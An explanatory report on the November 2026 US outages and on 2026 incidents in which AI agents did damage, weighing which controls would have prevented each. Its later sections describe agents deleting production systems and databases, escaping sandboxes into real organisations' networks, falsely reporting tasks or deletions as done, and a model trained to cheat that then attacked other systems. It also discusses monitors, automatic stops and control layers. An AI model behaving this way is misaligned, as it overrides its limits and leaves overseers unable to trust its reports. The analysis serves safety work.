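Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures stopped flights across the United States, cut Microsoft customers off from their email, delayed bank payments and took down a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. Many people suspected rogue AI, or hackers using AI. By late November, nobody had published evidence that an AI system had acted without instructions in any of these outages, whereas Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly made the change that took down Cost Explorer. AI probably contributed indirectly to some of the November failures by finding software flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them.

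### The halt to US flights

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between US airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. It had done this only twice before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during a system failure in January 2023, according to CBS News' *FAA ground stop halts flights at DFW and Dallas Love Field airports*. Some reports wrongly give the date as 12 November, when the Microsoft outage began.

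The trouble started during work on the private network that connects the centres. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA had to switch to fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, because a telecoms provider was retiring an old copper line there (KUAF, *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at the site. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports the FAA's initial finding that two sites, including El Dorado, flooded the network with data. *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) reports that the new equipment was misconfigured and overwhelmed slower, older systems across the country. The FAA then switched off the same function on over 60 other routers and halted further installations.

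TXK Today's *Texarkana’s first flight since nationwide ground stop takes off for DFW* quotes Duffy stressing that "it's the old hardware that went down". That may be true, but the flood of data came during work on new hardware. Duffy was also asking Congress for money to replace the network, which gave him a reason to emphasise its age. He later requested $50.1 billion, according to Rice's *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages*.

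Some people suspected an AI platform that the FAA uses for planning, but Duffy said there was "no possible way" it had played a role, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026). His denial is plausible because a badly configured router can flood a network without AI. The FAA also disabled one function on similar routers, which suggests that its engineers believe this is what happened.

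Counts of the cancelled flights vary widely. Hanson gives about 12,462 and adds that, according to the FAA, the stop did not directly cause all of them. FlightAware, a flight tracking service, counted 9,159 cancellations on Friday and more than 3,500 by about 7 a.m. on Saturday, which together come close to Hanson's total. Other reports give more than 18,000, and the Russian technology site iXBT cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 20,000. The higher totals may cover more days.

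### Microsoft's 24 hours without email

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and recovered at 16:10 UTC the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Other parts of Microsoft 365, the company's office software package, also lost some functions.

The cause was a defect in a fix that Microsoft began installing in July on its gateway servers, the machines that pass customers' requests to services such as Exchange Online. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, lists three conditions that exposed it: some servers were out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak.

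Under this load, processes on the servers kept waiting for one another until whole machines stopped responding. The system automatically sent their requests to other servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. If traffic stayed the same, each working server would have had to carry about five times its usual load. Engineers restarted servers, but the backlog often made them fail again.

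Microsoft's tests had missed the defect partly because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, explained this in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

Lamanna also wrote that the outage "was not a cyberattack or an issue caused by AI tooling". The final report also ruled out both, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft wrote the report and sells AI tools, so it had a reason to rule out AI. But its detailed explanation accounts for the outage without AI, and the company admitted several failures of its own.

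### The effects in Brazil, England and Japan

The Microsoft outage had effects far outside the United States. The Eurasia Review analysis *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines nationwide for 12 and 13 November. Lawyers need emailed codes to file documents online, and the codes were not arriving reliably.

NHS Supply Chain, which provides goods to the health service in England, had delays to incoming orders and to forms referring patients for home deliveries. Its warehouses and transport kept working, suppliers could use a separate website, and staff could telephone customers. Some British police forces also had trouble with email and online crime reports.

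Japan's digital minister asked Microsoft Japan on 20 November for a fuller investigation and measures to prevent another outage. The minister also wanted faster information about the scope and likely duration of any future failure. This was mild friction between a government and a foreign company over reliability, not AI.

The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments closed over the weekend while staff checked them, although Microsoft was already restoring its services. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported errors in the tools that connect their chatbots to Microsoft 365.

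### Failures at banks, the NSA, Apple and United Airlines

On Monday 16 November, customers reported problems at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and other banks. JPMorgan blamed a software bug affecting its on-premises systems and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to RadarOnline's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected, but some payments to or from other banks through the transfer service Zelle could be late.

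A fault at one large bank can look to customers like a failure of the whole banking system. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, called the JPMorgan outage an isolated incident, according to Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). It is unclear whether Bank of America and Wells Fargo had faults of their own.

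NSANet, the NSA's internal network for classified information, went down on 17 November. The agency attributed this to routine maintenance. Apple's App Store, iCloud and payment service also failed that week because of an internal update, according to Yeni Şafak's *ABD'de teknik aksaklıklar sonrası şeffaflık çağrısı*. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a technical fault at United Airlines disabled several applications for pilots for 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

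### How AI-found flaws can lead to outages

A patch, a software change that closes a security flaw, can also break something that worked before. Suppose a bank's login page and payment system share a flawed component, and the patch slightly changes the component's output so that the payment system can no longer read it. Staff would normally discover this on a test copy. If they expect criminals to exploit the flaw within hours, they may install the patch on the live system with little testing.

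AI models have greatly increased the number of flaws that staff must deal with. Anthropic claimed earlier in 2026 that its Mythos model had found more than ten thousand. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November alone, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

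Even very reliable patches become a problem in such numbers. If each patch independently has a chance *p* of causing an outage, the chance that *n* patches cause at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a made-up *p* of one in a thousand, 60 patches carry a risk of about 6 per cent and 1,200 carry a risk of about 70 per cent. If hurried testing doubles *p*, the risk from 1,200 patches rises to about 91 per cent. No organisation installs every patch that Microsoft releases, and real patches are not independent, but the risk still grows quickly with the number of patches.

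Of about 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4 per cent, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Organisations could install fewer patches if they fixed only the flaws that attackers will use, but nobody knows in advance which those will be, and AI can help attackers exploit flaws they would once have ignored.

Specialists disagree about whether this counts as a failure. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Fortune that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, and hopes it will ease once organisations have fixed the underlying problems. He could be right about today's software, but better models may keep finding flaws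 that current ones miss.

A clearer example of AI-found flaws interrupting services came in October, when AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, the owners of many sites, including government ones, briefly took them offline to fix the flaw rather than risk an attack.

### Which outages the patches explain

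The claim that patches caused the November outages comes mainly from a Washington Sun report of 18 November. According to three sources cited in the report, bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused that week's outages (quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026). A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for.

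A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fortune that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. This adds a named office to the anonymous sources, though his staff may have relied on the same briefings. On 24 November Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed recent banking glitches on AI-related security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

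The patching explanation is therefore probably right for at least some of the trouble at banks. It is less certain for JPMorgan, which mentioned a software bug, not a patch, in its public statement. Banks also have some reason to prefer this explanation, since an outage caused by protecting customers sounds better than one caused by carelessness. The NSA's "routine maintenance" could include patching, but the agency has not publicly confirmed this.

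Rushed patches do not explain the two largest failures. The FAA halted flights because of a router installation, which was needed because a copper line was being retired. A fix did cause the Microsoft outage, but Microsoft had rolled it out gradually over several weeks in July, and Lamanna did not connect the fix with a flaw found by AI. There is too little public evidence about the Apple and United outages to connect either one with flaws found by AI.

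Senior officials nevertheless described the outages in general terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared patches to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm but improves immunity (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). The comparison fits a patch that briefly interrupts a service, but not the FAA's router, which the agency was not installing to close a security flaw. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton blamed patching "on much larger scale" than before, but told a House committee that there was no sign the outages were related. Both statements can be true if separate organisations made separate mistakes under similar pressure.

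### Suspicion of rogue AI

The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, encouraged the idea that AI had acted on its own. On 16 November he told Fox News about a conversation with someone in the technology industry, whom he would not name. This person believed AI coding programs were fixing systems by themselves, and that each change caused others until old systems were overrun. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me".

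In this theory, an AI system rewrites live systems without instructions, while in the patch explanation people make the changes. Mullin provided no logs and did not name an AI agent or any system that one had changed.

The next day he told reporters that organisations were putting new technology "on top of really old computer systems", and spoke of "98 percent certainty" that there had been no cyberattack. That figure was his personal estimate and covered only cyberattacks, so it does not rule out a mistake by an AI agent that nobody had directed to do harm.

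Several members of Congress were not reassured. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, they would be the biggest in world history. That was an exaggeration, because large organisations often have technical failures, and a half-hour fault at one airline might have attracted little attention in a quieter week. Another Republican, John Kennedy, believed that hackers had caused the companies' outages and that AI was probably involved, but conceded he had seen no evidence of a coordinated attack.

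Some of the online suspicion of AI may not have been genuine. The Cato Institute cites reports that, during the outages, automated accounts spread conspiracy theories blaming AI. It also argues that AI may have prevented worse trouble by finding flaws before attackers did. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks that were prevented.

The evidence that rogue AI did not cause the outages is strongest for Microsoft, which has published a step-by-step account, and fairly strong for the FAA. JPMorgan and the NSA have released much less, so outsiders cannot rule out that an AI agent caused their outages. System logs showing which accounts made the changes would help settle the question.

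### What the headlines claimed

*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarised the Washington Sun report under a headline that blamed AI for the "massive outages". Tangermann explains in the article that organisations had overwhelmed their own systems with updates meant to protect them from AI-assisted attacks. The headline also presents three sources' accounts of private conversations as an admission.

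On the same day, Stanciuc (2026) used a more accurate headline, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, and specified that AI had found the flaws. The headline attributes the explanation to the banks and the NSA, though readers could still think they were explaining every US outage. The Washington Sun's phrase "AI-driven patches" is more ambiguous, because readers could take it to mean that AI wrote or installed the patches.

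Fortune's headlines changed within a day. On 17 November the magazine wrote that the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI", although officials were denying an attack and Mullin had only passed on a theory about overloaded systems. Forlini's headline the next day attributed a key role in "some outages" to AI, though not the role readers might expect.

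Many of these articles rely on the same Washington Sun report. A reader who saw the claim in five places might think that five newsrooms had confirmed it, when most had only repeated it.

### Demands for an inquiry and the findings so far

On 17 November, the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee demanded a full explanation of the ground stop. "Identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed," they wrote in a letter quoted in *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). L3Harris had told them that it had to convert more than 3,600 routers and had installed 400, of which 69 were operating. The senators wanted installations to stop until the FAA had improved its testing and obtained independent validation.

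The FAA is investigating with L3Harris, although the investigation also needs to cover L3Harris's own work. The OCC plans a closer review of the JPMorgan outage to check the information it received. Microsoft's 20 November report is the most complete finding published so far. Hanson notes that no federal agency has published an account of the outages as a group.

One possible investigator, the Cyber Safety Review Board, has had no members since the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025. Even with members, it might not have reviewed these outages, since none of its three completed reviews dealt with an accidental outage. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 17 November to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had proposed a similar board with the power to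 compel evidence. If Congress does not pass these bills by 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

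## Which controls were missing and which would have prevented the damage

The table compares the limits that operators had in place with the ones that were missing or failed.

| Case | Control in place | Control missing or failed | Harm | Evidence that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Kiro's default request for authorisation; a rule requiring second approval | Narrow permissions; enforcement of the rule | One service down in part of mainland China, reportedly for 13 hours | Moderate: the key detail comes from anonymous sources |
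| PocketOS, April 2026 | Test environment; written rules | Narrow access key; delay on deletions; separate recent backup | Car rental firms without current records for a weekend | Fairly strong: the hosting company supports the central facts |
| OpenAI's package service, July 2026 | Sandbox; security alerts | Rate limit; action on the June alert | Internal research service down | Very strong: OpenAI's admission and logs |
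| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sandbox without direct internet access | Effective isolation; monitoring; usual product safeguards | Private data and credentials copied | Very strong: admission, logs and outside investigators |
| DseWiki, May to July 2026 | Permission only to read the web | Effective block on writing; cap on total traffic | Thousands of posts for volunteers to deal with | Strong: the wiki's records and OpenAI's confirmation |
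| Wikidata Query Service, May 2026 | Unknown | Cap on total queries | Possible contribution to a partial outage | Weak for the outage |
| UN and US government sites, 2026 | Unknown | Limit on repeated attempts after a refusal | Extra load; no confirmed breach | Probable for the UN site; strong for the US sites |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Portal's blocks on some requests | OpenAI's usual safeguards; monitoring at both organisations | Non-public files read | Strong: OpenAI's admission and a confirmed vulnerability |
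| Anthropic's cyber tests, 2026 | Simulated targets; a statement that there was no internet | Closed internet connection; real-time monitoring | Break-ins at four organisations, with records deleted at one | Very strong: Anthropic's admission and experiments |
| Google's and Meta's cyber tests, 2026 | Simulated targets | Isolation from real companies | Three companies reached by Google's models and one by Meta's | Moderate: few public details |
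| UK AISI's tests, July 2026 | Security monitoring | Limits on which sites and people agents could contact | 19 unsanctioned actions; no resulting harm found | Very strong: AISI's own report |
| Grok's images, December 2025 to January 2026 | Some filters of unknown strength | Effective filter before publication | About three million sexualised images, by one estimate | Strong, but users requested the images |
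| US outages, November 2026 | Varied | Adequate testing of changes, at least at Microsoft | Flights, email and bank payments disrupted | No published evidence that AI acted without instructions |

### Narrow permissions and second-person approval

Limited permissions and an enforced second approval would have helped most at Amazon and PocketOS. At Amazon, a role that could not delete a production environment would have blocked Kiro from deleting one as a repair, and a second approval would have let a colleague refuse the deletion. At PocketOS, the agent's deletion would have failed if its key could only change web addresses.

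Tighter permissions would have done much less at Hugging Face, at the Medicare portal or in Anthropic's tests. Agents there exploited software flaws or used other people's credentials, so the permissions on their own accounts mattered little. xAI could have let Grok send images privately to the user without letting it post them on X, which would have reduced the spread of fake nudes but not stopped people from making them.

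Human approval is slow. If an agent proposes 40 changes a day and a colleague spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take almost seven hours. A company can keep most of the speed by requiring approval only for changes that it cannot easily undo. Narrow permissions don't delay individual changes, but someone has to work out in advance what the agent will need, and the agent gets stuck if that person leaves something out.

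### Separate backups

PocketOS would have benefited most from a recent backup that the agent's key could not access. Crane could then have restored a copy from the previous night, for example, instead of one three months old. A backup might have saved Amazon less time, because the published accounts mention no lost data and engineers still had to rebuild the service.

Backups can restore deleted records, but they cannot undo the copying of private files or remove a published image, so they would not have helped in most of the other cases. They require storage space and regular practice at restoring data, and they leave private data in more places. They are still one of the easiest controls to justify because they do not slow the agent.

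### No internet access by default

Closing the internet connection would have prevented all the break-ins in Anthropic's tests, and probably the incidents at Google, Meta and AISI. OpenAI had closed the direct connection before the Hugging Face intrusion but left the package service connected. It could have installed the necessary packages in advance and closed that route too.

This control is harder to apply to agents that look things up online, as in the DseWiki, Wikimedia, UN and Medicare cases. OpenAI has since built a partial substitute. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use without contacting live sites. If OpenAI had used it in June, the agent researching medical spending could not have reached the Medicare portal.

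Stored pages go out of date and may not respond as a live website would. OpenAI says training and "most evaluation" do not need live access, but some tests do, such as AISI's tests of realistic attacks. Customers also want agents that can book, buy and search on real websites, so offline training does not protect the owners of those websites once a model is on sale.

### Rate limits on outgoing requests

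A cap would have helped most where the volume itself caused the damage. It might have kept OpenAI's package service running, and it would have reduced the number of posts on DseWiki and the load on Wikidata. It would have made no difference at PocketOS, where a single command deleted the database, and probably little at the Medicare portal, where the agent needed only about an hour.

The operator has to apply the cap to all its agents together. If 1,200 agents may each send ten requests a minute, one website can receive 12,000 a minute without any agent exceeding its limit. To enforce a combined cap, the operator needs a central point that counts the traffic to each website. The cap also slows legitimate work, such as downloading a large public dataset, unless the operator arranges an exception with the website's owner.

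### An experiment with interacting agents

A limit on outgoing requests does not cover the work that agents create for one another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines this and other problems through a two-week study in which twenty invited AI researchers tried to disrupt a group of agents.

The six agents shared chat servers with their owners, other people and one another. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations. The virtual machines protected the researchers' personal computers, but almost nothing limited what an agent could do inside its own machine. It could run any command there and rewrite its own operating instructions.

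The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Their eleven main case studies include agents that passed unsafe practices to other agents, used computing resources without control, or made a service unavailable. In one experiment, they made four escalating attempts to draw agents into endless loops that would waste resources.

Approval can also fail when an agent asks the wrong person for it. A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and asked the researcher, rather than its owner, to confirm. It then disabled its own access to email and claimed that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Approval therefore has to come from someone with authority over the system,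 and software outside the agent has to check who is giving it.

Ash also gave a list of 124 email records to a non-owner who claimed to be in a hurry. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, then disclosed the number when the same person asked for the full email. A control to prevent such disclosures would have to check everything the agent sends, because the request may not mention the number.

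Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Their participants were trying to cause trouble, so many of the cases are closer to misuse than to agents acting without instructions. The agents ran on early, faulty software, rarely worked independently for long, and resisted some attacks. The study is therefore good evidence of what agents with broad access can do in a hostile setting, but weak evidence of how they would behave in an ordinary office.

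### Monitoring that someone acts on

In several of these experiments, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't, so monitoring has to check the system itself.

Monitoring can help staff stop an agent, but an alert can come too late to prevent damage. AISI staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active on the live internet for three days. At the Medicare portal, even a same-day alert might have come after the agent had read the files. At PocketOS, nobody could have responded to an alert in nine seconds.

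OpenAI received an alert on 27 June but let its tests continue, so one missing control in the Hugging Face intrusion was a rule for responding to alerts. Anthropic had no such alert. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair for the period before July, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

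Good monitoring takes a lot of computing power and staff time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. If a monitor wrongly flags 50 of 50,000 test runs, and each alarm takes half an hour to check, staff spend 25 hours on false alarms. Tired reviewers may then start to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training programme, where people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms.

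### An automatic stop and the Knight Capital precedent

Financial regulators faced a similar problem long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital's system sent millions of erroneous orders to the stock market because of an error in installing new code. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the orders continued for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The losses almost bankrupted it.

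Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error, according to Advisor.ca's summary of the order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. The firm also had a tool for monitoring risk, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. As Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains, orders therefore did not stop automatically when the firm exceeded its preset financial limits. The system kept trading while staff looked for the fault.

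The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the ones it had. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires firms that trade directly on the market to control the risks. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists safeguards that include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

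An automatic stop could have limited the damage in several of the 2026 cases. OpenAI could have halted its agents when one of them created an unauthorised administrator account, or when their posts to one wiki passed a set number. In Anthropic's tests, the first connection to the live internet would have been a good trigger, because the tests should not have had any. X could have suspended Grok's image editing when the number of sexualised images surged, instead of leaving it unrestricted until 8 January.

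Knight's problem was easier in one respect, because a trading firm can set its limit as a sum of money, while many harmful actions by an agent can't be measured that way. PocketOS's agent sent one valid command, and a stop triggered afterwards would have been too late. To prevent the damage, software would have had to hold the command before it ran, which is close to requiring approval.

A stop also interrupts good work when it triggers by mistake. If it halts an agent halfway through moving a database, it may leave the system in a worse state than before the move. Operators therefore need a safe way to pause or reverse a job as well as a way to end it.

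### Why layers must be independent

Operators can combine controls so that one catches what another misses. This helps less when the controls can fail for the same reason.

Suppose agents make 120,000 attempts to do something forbidden, and an operator has three layers of protection that each miss one attempt in 100. An attempt succeeds only if all three miss it. If the layers are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the expected number that get through is

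120,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.12

There is then only about one chance in nine that even a single attempt succeeds. Now suppose that all three layers depend on one shared component, such as a login system, and that every miss happens because this component has failed. All three then miss the same attempts, and the expected number is

120,000 × 0.01 = 1,200

The second and third layers add nothing in this case, although each one tested alone would look exactly as good as before.

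The two results are extremes. If the shared weakness causes only a tenth of each layer's misses, it still lets one attempt in 1,000 past all three layers, or about 120 in total. The operator would gain far more from removing that weakness than from adding a fourth layer that shares it.

These figures are made up, and the calculation assumes that every attempt is equally hard to catch. Real agents learn from failed attempts and may share what worked, as they did on OpenAI's message boards. After the first success, many more may follow by the same route, so even separate layers may protect less well than calculated.

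Several of the cases had a single point of failure. PocketOS's database and its backups were in the same storage volume, so one command made both unavailable to the customer. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions and the network plans both relied on the mistaken belief that there was no internet connection. OpenAI's sandboxes kept agents apart from one another and from the internet, but all the sandboxes used the same package service, and agents used it to get around both restrictions.

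### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

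OpenAI used this time to put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code and to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. It designed the new network limits so that compromising one service would not be enough to give an agent internet access. This addresses the weakness of the package service.

The company also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Lightweight detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

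The second rule corrects the mistake of 27 June, because tests no longer continue by default when staff are unsure. But the two periods can add up to an hour, which is longer than Knight Capital's disaster lasted. The system would work much better against an intrusion that develops over days than against a sudden deletion. OpenAI wrote in August that it wanted to move towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

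Despite these changes, a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training again. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use.

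OpenAI ended its second pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains these models without live internet access. It may restore wider access once its safeguards improve, but Engadget noted that the company had not said what those improvements would be.

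OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that its new requirements slow the release of models. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after its July disclosures, and briefly paused internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. Most had restarted by that date, but some still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

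Its most important addition is software that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than OpenAI's arrangement and might stop even a single harmful command, if the software detects it in time.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to give the test environment no outside connection by default except to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and report any success. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline.

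Instructions should now tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone leaves a connection open. The new wording would still apply in that case, but it only works if the model cooperates, so the connection should also be closed.

In the spring, before it discovered the break-ins, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. This work still missed a serious risk because, as Anthropic admits, it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

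### Evidence that the new safeguards work

Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own tests. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the new training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that these agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before resuming training.

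These tests improved security because OpenAI found the flaws before a model in training could use them. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the repair benefited other organisations too. The tests also showed that OpenAI's first set of stronger barriers was inadequate, and agents may find more flaws in the repaired version.

OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This reassurance is fairly narrow because it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

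Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

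Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise elsewhere. These results are encouraging about the sandbox, but they come from past tests and don't measure how often the new blocking software will miss an escape. A published trial of that software on escape attempts not used to develop it, with counts of misses and false alarms, would be much stronger evidence.

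### Better controls or better-behaved models

The table supports the view that developers and their customers mainly need better controls, because an ordinary control was missing in almost every case where an AI agent did damage. Controls also work when nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does. For example, an access key that cannot delete a database protects the database from current and future models, and from careless engineers.

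The opposing view is that the models' own behaviour must change, because useful agents need access and nobody can foresee every way they might misuse it. The agent in the Medicare case had a legitimate reason to visit the portal. A model that stopped when the portal refused its requests would have caused no breach, even if nobody at OpenAI had thought about Australian government websites. The same behaviour would have helped at DseWiki and the UN statistics platform.

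Some evidence suggests that training causes the problem, so changing the training could reduce it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which it could get a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. But another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour on real systems. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

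OpenAI now combines the two approaches. During training, when it is less certain how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, when the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

In most of the cases in the table, operators could have added better controls at the time, and these would have prevented or greatly reduced most of the serious damage. Such controls are less adequate for agents that work on the open web, where the operator does not control the websites and a strict list of permitted addresses would defeat the agent's purpose.

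A developer that relied on good behaviour there would need to know before release that its model would stop when it should. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that in its four break-ins. It has since added a test with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution, but says that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

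## How incidents are reported to affected organisations and other governments

An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered needs to know what the agent did so that it can fix the vulnerability, replace stolen credentials and check whether anyone else got in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australian MPs that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify affected organisations.

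NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Either can happen without the owner of the affected computer knowing about the incident, so a report to a regulator does not replace notifying the owner.

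### How long the affected organisations waited

| Case | Event to detection by OpenAI | Detection to notification | Notification to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Same day | 1 day (21 July) |
| DseWiki | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| Medicare portal | 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | 29 days (to 10 September) | 14 days (to 24 September) |

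The Hugging Face row overstates how fast OpenAI was. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

In the Medicare case, Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team may have found it earlier, so detection took at most 54 days and the warning came at least 29 days after detection. TechRadar puts the time from breach to warning at 84 days rather than 83, which is consistent with counting from 18 June, the US date of the break-in.

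OpenAI has not said publicly when it discovered the DseWiki posts or when, if ever, it contacted the wiki's administrators. The agents started posting on 11 May, and outside researchers published their findings 116 days later, on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

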